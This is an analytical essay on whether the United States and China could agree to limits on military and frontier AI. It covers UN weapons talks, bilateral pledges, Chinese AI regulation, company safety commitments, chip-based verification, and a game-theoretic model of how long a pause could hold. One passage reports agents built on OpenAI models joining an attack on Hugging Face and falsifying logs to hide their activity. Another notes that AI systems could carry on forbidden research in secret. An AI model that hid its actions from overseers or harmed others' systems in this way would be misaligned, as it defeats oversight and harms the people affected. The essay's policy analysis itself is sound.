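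In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on AI weapons but left its legal status open. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that found American and Russian diplomats had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that the cuts removed language on ethics and on making weapons predictable and reliable. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Tan writes for Xinhua, a Chinese state agency with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the details come from the Post's three sources and the documents it saw.

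The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia, without support from any other state, blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, while a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

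Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority made concessions on the final night. It first agreed that the instrument could mix binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning it offered to leave the question of legal force for later, as long as states would "negotiate" something that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text and the prohibitions were gone.

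Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral. But the conference president confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more hopeful than the campaigners. She says in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding instrument is still possible, since the experts now have two years to draft a text and recommend its legal status.

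Russia's behaviour in Geneva fits the sceptics' expectation that rivals will stay out of demanding agreements, but it fits less well with the expectation that they will cheat in secret. A government that planned to sign a treaty and ignore it would have little reason to argue until dawn over a verb. Russia apparently expected that even starting negotiations would put it at some disadvantage.

The United States was on the same side, so the conference offers no example of a limit that would have bound only the United States. Because the conference decides by consensus, it could not have adopted one if the United States objected. The Dutch chair of the expert talks has warned that frustrated governments might write a separate treaty elsewhere. That treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and China, Russia and the United States probably would not.

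### What China's support for a weapons treaty amounts to

China sounds more favourable. In 2021 it told the convention's previous review conference that the world needed rules on military AI, as the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported. In October 2025 it repeated its support for negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", by which it meant that governments must first agree on what such a weapon is and which ones the rules would cover.

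Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains the definition that China proposed in 2022. China would ban a weapon only if it had all five of these features:

- it is lethal
- nobody can intervene while it operates
- nobody can switch it off
- its effects are indiscriminate
- it evolves in ways that nobody controls

The ban China wants would cover only weapons that have all five of the features it lists. A drone that chose and killed people without approval would fall outside it if the operator could call the drone back or if its software stayed the same after launch. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would barely constrain China. China also wants "appropriate" human involvement in other autonomous weapons, but it defines the term loosely enough that a person could supervise a weapon without approving each attack.

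A treaty on these terms would be shallow, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. China would probably comply with it, but that would be very little evidence of how China would treat a cap on frontier AI. The United States could sign it without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

China's support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is untested. When 156 states backed a resolution on these weapons at the UN General Assembly in 2025, China abstained, while Russia and the United States voted against it. As long as those two countries block negotiations, China can favour a treaty in principle without having to accept a definition that would restrict its own drones. China has at least stated its narrow definition openly. Its position is similar in substance to the American one, since both allow autonomous weapons under some human supervision.

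American policy is also changing. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several of the safeguards that American diplomats helped to remove from the UN text. According to Tan, Trump ordered in June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days, but the administration had not published an update by late September. The US-led Political Declaration, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls for a responsible human chain of command over military AI. If the new directive weakened that control, the United States would be departing from a declaration it wrote. This would break no law, which is one reason such declarations offer little protection.

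### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

In mid-2024 the White House said that China had refused to commit to human control over nuclear decisions, but in November Xi Jinping made that commitment jointly with Joe Biden. This suggests that China's refusal of the Seoul blueprint two months earlier did not reflect a plan to let software control nuclear weapons. China may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

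The joint statement by the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still detect an apparent attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. The two governments did not arrange inspections, and Russia did not join the statement. As the NSCAI argued, such a pledge can be useful even without inspections.

The September 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi is a promise to talk about AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, and an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry continued to call it AI, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes. This difference in wording is trivial, but a similar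 difference over a technical threshold would matter.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or who will respond on each side. Experts in the two countries have suggested covering similar incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the channel would probably cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In Global Times, the Chinese researcher Chen Jing proposes starting with loss of control over advanced models, serious real-world harm and large-scale misuse across borders. Under Chen's proposal, each side would report what happened, who seemed responsible and how it was responding, without revealing the model itself.

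The channel depends on each government knowing what its own companies have done. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their activity. If similar agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to work out what had happened before it could persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

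The public terms do not require governments to report accidents and set no deadline for reports, so a government that kept quiet about an accident would not clearly be breaking its word. It would also gain no lead in AI by staying silent. The channel could be valuable in a crisis, but regular use of it would be weak evidence that either country would respect a limit on its own AI development.

In November the two leaders apparently went further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That Xinhua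 passage did not mention military operations, so Bessent's statement is the evidence for the more specific promise.

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approves a long list of computer-generated targets in a few seconds is involved in a sense, and a single drone strike is probably not a major operation. On that reading, the November understanding would permit the practice that the deleted UN clause on reviewing targets was supposed to prevent.

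### Whether China has comparable rules at home

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Trump was therefore wrong about the services that Chinese companies offer the public when he said in November that China had no guardrails.

Technical guidance from 2024 explains how to test the model. The company draws a random sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject.

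Beijing enforces these rules. It had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. In the first stage of a campaign in spring 2025, regulators took action against more than 3,500 AI products, many of them small apps that had skipped required steps or offered banned functions such as undressing people in photographs. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

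Most of this control concerns what AI tells Chinese citizens. The first category of forbidden output is anything that offends "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. The rules do not limit a model's capability or the compute used to train it, and they exempt models that are not offered to the public. A company could therefore train a very powerful model in private without registering it, and the rules would not prevent a secret advance by the army.

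A model can also pass the Chinese tests and still be easy to misuse. DeepSeek offers a registered chatbot, but one of its models did very badly in the American government misuse test that Anthropic cites. In the United States, by contrast, no federal statute requires companies to get approval before releasing a chatbot, but a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

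China's domestic rules are stricter than American ones in general, but not on the dangers that an agreement on frontier AI would address. The rules do show that Beijing can make its companies obey when it cares about the result. That would make it harder for the government to excuse a future breach by saying it had lost track of its own developers.

According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, China's leadership sees domestic control and international competition as separate matters and is still reluctant to accept outside limits on AI development. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Polyansky, opposed proposed limits on military uses of AI, saying the technology was an important element of national security, though he supported broader AI regulation through the UN, according to the Ukrainian site iPress. Speaking for the United States at the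 same meeting, Michael Kratsios rejected international control of AI.

### How companies kept the Seoul promises

In one case, Chinese and American companies made the same safety promise with the same deadline. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Four more joined later, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do this.

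Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published frameworks by the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft, then missed the date it had set for the final version by about three months. None of the three Chinese signatories met the deadline.

The American companies clearly did better, although the comparison is narrow because the Chinese signatories were start-ups and did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. DeepSeek and Alibaba joined 15 other Chinese companies in a separate pledge on safety testing and transparency that December. Anthropic's finding that few leading Chinese developers publish safety test results also suggests that Chinese companies are behind. Anthropic competes with these companies, but anyone can check what they publish.

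Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied. In April OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This applies the argument about one-sided constraints to a company instead of a country. OpenAI was open about the condition, but a commitment that can be relaxed when a rival drops its safeguards offers the least protection in a close race.

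No government was a party to these pledges, so they are indirect evidence of how governments treat commitments. They suggest that American companies would find a disclosure requirement easier to meet than Chinese companies would, because Chinese companies have had less practice and less public pressure. They reveal little about whether companies would comply with a cap on training, because no company has yet had to give up an important model to keep a pledge.

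### The accusations about copying American models

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies used distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

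American companies' terms of service forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. A Chinese developer that hides its identity to get around those terms is breaking a contract and may be breaking American law. The same goes for people who smuggle restricted chips. But China has made no agreement with the United States to refrain from distillation or to enforce American chip controls. Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to hold China back, so there is little reason to expect it to enforce them.

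If the accusations are accurate, several Chinese companies were willing to break rules on a large scale for commercial advantage, and Beijing defended the method instead of investigating. American negotiators would be unwise to assume that the same companies would respect a training cap in a future agreement unless China's government made them. The 2015 hacking pledge, which covered theft for commercial gain, is better evidence of whether the state itself keeps its commitments, because Xi had accepted it.

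### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours arms control because it trails the United States, and that it intends to cheat on whatever it signs. If China wanted American companies to stop so that it could overtake them, it could have praised Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown and offered to take part. Instead, its foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported that the ministry wanted development to be open and inclusive.

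China has not publicly asked for the kind of agreement that sceptics fear it would break. None of its main proposals on AI would cap the size or capability of frontier models. The weapons ban it proposes is too narrow to slow anyone, and its new organisation in Shanghai is mainly for sharing technology and training. These proposals don't fit a simple plan to lure the United States into a freeze.

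Another explanation for China's reply is that Amodei combined the slowdown with tighter controls on chips for China, so Beijing could not welcome the plan without seeming to accept its own containment. In the Los Angeles Times' report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to compute. China might respond differently to equal limits without chip controls, and might even want such a deal for the reasons Dodge and Hochberg suggest.

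Trump has described China's position in two incompatible ways. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). By the end of the summit, he was responding to calls to slow down by saying that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" and that the United States would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The first statement is closer to what Beijing said in public that month.

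China's response to an offer of equal limits, with some easing of chip controls in return, would reveal more about its intentions than its reaction to a plan written against it. A refusal would suggest that China wants to keep racing rather than lure others into limits it would ignore. If it accepted the limits but resisted inspections, there would be much stronger reason to suspect that it meant to cheat, although it might also resist because it feared exposing other military secrets.

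## Whether a breach could be caught in time to answer it

Even if Beijing accepted equal limits on frontier AI, Washington would have to learn of any serious breach early enough to respond. The danger is a secret advance, meaning hidden AI development by a country that has agreed to stop or slow down. The response window is the time the other side has to react before that advance becomes decisive. A treaty can hold with mediocre inspectors if this window is long, but can fail even with excellent ones if it is short.

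### Why inspectors would count chips

A trained AI model is a file, so inspectors cannot count models the way governments once counted battleships. The owner can copy a model in hours, store it on a few drives and use it for both permitted and forbidden work. An inspector who examined every model a company handed over would learn nothing about any it had withheld.

Proposals for verifying limits on frontier AI therefore concentrate on chips, data centres and electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that training a frontier model requires enormous computing power, and that the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It adds that this much hardware sits in large buildings, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms.

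Few companies can make AI hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record most new AI chips before anyone could hide them.

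### What inspectors would have to do

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for limiting frontier AI and found that they rely on much the same methods. Inspectors would have to watch declared data centres, track new chips from the factory to those data centres, and find any existing chips that governments had not declared.

At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips and install tamper-proof cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that governments could start this immediately if they let inspectors in. Remote checks, in which a chip proves its own location, would be less intrusive but need more development. Inspectors could also measure a site's power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to check whether the results match. If the inspectors still had doubts, the operator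 could switch the chips off.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect these methods to be technically sufficient at declared sites, since a complete shutdown is always possible. They reach a similar conclusion about new chips, because governments could halt production at any factory inspectors could not track. Both conclusions assume that governments would allow these measures. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

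Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. A government can show inspectors the data centres it has, but it cannot easily prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists this burden of proof among the main difficulties, along with the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms agreements. If inspectors tracked all new chips, however, a hidden stock could not grow after the agreement began, and it would slowly age.

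### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could detect most data centres with computing power equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if their owners were not trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

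Smaller data centres are much harder to detect because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and use similar amounts of power. There are also many more of them. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies might find smaller sites, but a government determined to hide a site might succeed with a larger one. They say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

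The importance of a site this size depends on the limit it would break. The table gives rough training times, assuming each H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and developers achieve 40% of that. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4, two leading American models of 2025, are speculative estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Training run | Operations | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
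|---|---|---|---|
| The ceiling in MIRI's proposal | 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 months | 19 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 5 months |

A cap near the level of Grok 4 could hold for some time even if inspectors missed a site of 10,000 chips. MIRI's much lower ceiling could not, so Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, which would need about five years to reach it. But satellites cannot reliably find groups of chips larger than 16 and much smaller than 10,000, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informers and intelligence agencies to find them.

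Any cap also becomes harder to verify as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the four years in the table would shrink to 16 months after one year and about five months after two. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail.

### What chip smuggling shows

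The smuggling of American chips into China is good evidence that chips get past the present controls, but Dodge and Hochberg treat it as proof that nobody could enforce limits on hardware. Under the present controls, the United States does most of the policing and Beijing has no duty to help. American officials can license a sale without following the chip to the building where it ends up. An agreement of the kind Koopmanschap and Barten describe would track chips to the data centre and require both governments to account for them.

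The record of existing chips is incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their corporate owners. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in legitimate use, since public records miss a lot of ordinary business. The number is therefore a poor measure of how many chips smugglers have moved, but it does set a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

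Smuggling could be a bigger problem for a treaty than for export controls. If 100,000 chips went missing, about 0.5% of the world's stock, the balance of computing power between the United States and China would hardly change, and export controls would still be useful. But a government that gathered those chips in a single hidden site could repeat GPT-5's training run in less than three weeks. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

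Smuggled chips spread among many commercial buyers are much less dangerous than a secret state project, but a treaty would still have to bring them under monitoring when it took effect. Owners who had bought them illegally would need some assurance that they could declare them without punishment. In the longer term, as China makes more of its own AI chips, inspectors at TSMC will see a smaller share of the total and will also need access to Chinese factories.

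### Whether anyone could verify a ban on research

Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better training methods so that a cap on computing stays effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how inspectors could check such a ban. It cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models of 2024 required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

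Researchers can do only some of their work on a small number of chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Testing them at scale requires hardware that inspectors have a better chance of finding. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, most of which focus on people and organisations. They include interviews with researchers, resident auditors, AI systems that review a company's code, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1 to 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

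AI systems are doing more of the research on training methods, which could make a ban on it harder to verify. They are easier to copy than human researchers and harder to find. They could also keep working in secret where a human researcher might defect and expose the project, as Vladimir Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors could monitor declared AI systems more closely than people, with fewer legal objections, but that would not help them find undeclared ones. A ban would probably slow the improvement of training methods but not stop it.

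### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for a verified slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published in July 2026. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the new scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

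In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI until 2035, when it matches top human experts, then pause for five years. Both countries declare their computing power, and inspectors count the chips. Developers may train models only in audited data centres and must make their research transparent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with their governments and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

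The plan's supporters think verification would be cheap. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects.

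Even if the 99% figure is right, the other 1% would come to about 200,000 chips at today's numbers. The claim about keeping pace is also more reassuring before 2035 than after it. A small secret project would fall behind the open projects while they are advancing, but once they pause, it could pass them by continuing to advance. *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial remaining uncertainty about covert projects, and disagreement about them during the writing.

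### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much time a country has to respond to a secret advance, using Plan A as the main example. The model has a leader and a follower, roughly the United States and China. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and slows as it narrows, because the follower has less left to learn.

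If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. Measured in months of its normal progress, G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is about 0.133, so T is about 12 months. Without diffusion, the follower would catch up in six.

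In Gan's model, a six-month lead gives the leader about a year. The calculation behind Amodei's plan allows less time because it assumed that Chinese developers would not slow down as they drew closer. The extra time in Gan's model comes entirely from the follower's dependence on the leader, which supports the argument that an American slowdown would slow China too.

In Gan's simulations, a one-sided pause lowers the risk of catastrophe almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length. The simulations start from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both countries race, the combined chance is 80%. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, it falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. But an agreement lets the pause last longer, because the leader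 does not have to restart to avoid being overtaken. A mutual pause of 36 months lowers the chance to 2.3%.

These results assume that the first country to build AI better than top human experts removes the danger from its rival's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. If the rival instead reaches the same level, the chance of catastrophe is 94% even if the leader pauses for 12 months, and 79% if both countries pause for 24 months.

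Some ways of slowing down unilaterally could make matters worse. A rule that caps the leader's monthly risk at a fixed level lowers the danger from its own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined danger from 80% to 97% when the follower keeps racing. The rule slows the leader mainly at the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives a less careful rival time to catch up.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

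Gan asks when two countries would sign and keep an agreement to pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly without being caught, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring to hold.

If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own development and the two race. A cheater therefore expects a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught within the response window reaches about 32%, because the expected payoff is then (0.68 × 3.2) + (0.32 × 1.0), or about 2.5, roughly the same as for complying.

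Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of catching a cheater within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from having an agreement instead of a race. That limits m to about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

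The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so an agreement is possible. But both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that begins to cheat later has more computing power and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner, even though the gap between their models has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after monitoring costs |
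|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs so much that both countries would rather race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Plan A's 60-month pause would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing or some other help to last that long. The next table shows how far the 18.9-month date moves when one assumption changes.

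| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Month 31.8 is also where Gan's calculation stops, because the 36-month pause would then end before a new cheater could overtake.

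### How much weight the model can bear

Gan chose the inputs, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on controlling AI, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. The general result, that the time to respond shrinks if hidden computing power can grow during a pause, is more reliable.

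Deterrence in this model also gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, 68% of secret advances would succeed. Cutting this to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, which by Gan's figures would cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 each country gains from the agreement. An American president who thought Chinese leaders might misjudge the odds would probably want the higher standard.

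The outcome also depends on what a cheating follower gains by overtaking the leader. In the simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6, although Gan treats overtaking as decisive. The follower gains only if its temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for hacking. Bauschard raised this doubt about Amodei's plan.

Estimates of the danger matter at least as much. When Gan uses the simulation's own risks in the game, the leader's threat to restart the race is empty. A race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, even after catching the follower in a breach. The agreement cannot hold until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and it fails again after month 10.4. If a country developing AI at full speed has only a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, both countries gain so little from the agreement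 that it lasts about three days at the original monitoring cost. Supporters of limits therefore cannot assume that greater danger always strengthens an agreement, because governments must fear a race enough to pay for monitoring but still be willing to return to one.

Gan also leaves out false alarms, which would make a country restart when nobody had cheated, and the security risk of letting inspectors in.

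### Why near-equal rivals have less time

A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it catches up. In Gan's model, if such a follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

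When two countries have equally capable models, a cheater has no gap to close and is ahead from the first day. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is harmless. If a cheater needs a six-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement never works, but if it needs a 12-month lead, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

Anything that slows the follower gives the leader more time. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, through better security at American companies, lengthens it to 14.9 months. This favours Amodei's approach of protecting the American lead before seeking a deal.

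But a lead can also make the follower less willing to comply. Gan first assumes that each country would end up with half the control over AI after a race. If the leader could expect 60%, the follower would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to cheat. The last workable date would then fall from month 18.9 to month 2.9. American negotiators might have to offer China something to offset this, such as a share in the benefits of AI or an easing of chip controls.

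### How far behind China is

Gan's six-month lag is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch's published comparison covers models up to December 2025.

More recent tests give similar figures but differ on the trend. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that, by the agency's measure, Chinese models were losing ground. Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to an American model only four months older than itself.

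Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 placed third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September.

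These tests all compare released models. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, so the gap inside the laboratories may be larger, and outsiders know even less about unreleased Chinese models. More importantly, nobody has measured how long China would take to catch up if the United States stopped, because the United States has never stopped. That time depends on how much Chinese progress comes from diffusion. The table applies Gan's formula to several measured lags and leaves out any acceleration as AI improves.

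| Lag in months | Catch-up with no diffusion | With half of progress from diffusion | With 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 16.1 |

If the lag is seven months, Epoch AI's average, the response window starts above Gan's minimum of 6.9 months in every column, but only barely if China learns nothing from American models. If the lag is four months, an agreement could begin only if China got most of its progress from diffusion. Some diffusion is almost certain, since the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation alone accounts for about half of the gap Chinese developers have closed. But its estimates are rough, and a difference of two or three months in the real lag could decide whether an agreement is workable.

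### Exit terms

An agreement must also say how a country can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the exit terms of earlier treaties. START let a party withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had threatened its supreme interests. New START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set the notice period at three months.

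Finke recommends that a cap on training last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and that members be able to leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to rival its members. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. With a longer notice period, members might still be waiting to leave when the outsider's data centre was ready.

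A four-month wait before restarting development is reasonable for a country that leaves because of an outsider, but too slow for one that has caught another member cheating. In Gan's model, the wait raises the catch-up time needed from 6.9 months to 10.9, and the agreement would fail within its first six months. Negotiators would need a separate rule that let a country resume development as soon as inspectors confirmed a serious breach.

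A short pause is safer than a long one because, if it ends before a cheater can catch up, the leader restarts while still ahead, even if nobody has noticed the cheating. With Gan's numbers, a first pause of up to 12 months would end in time. A renewal after one year would have to be shorter than 8.6 months, and one after two years shorter than 5.7 months. Before each renewal, inspectors would also have to confirm that nobody had started cheating during the previous pause.

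### Prepared responses

Governments can save time by deciding in advance how to respond to a breach. Suppose inspectors need three months to find a secret project, the government takes two months to confirm the evidence and agree on a response, and companies need one month to restart. The total of six months would fit within the 8.6-month window after one year of Gan's pause, but not within the 5.7-month window after two years.

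Governments have usually been much slower. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of breaching it. That delay probably did limited harm because the breach involved only one type of missile, but a hidden AI project could overtake a paused rival several times over in five years.

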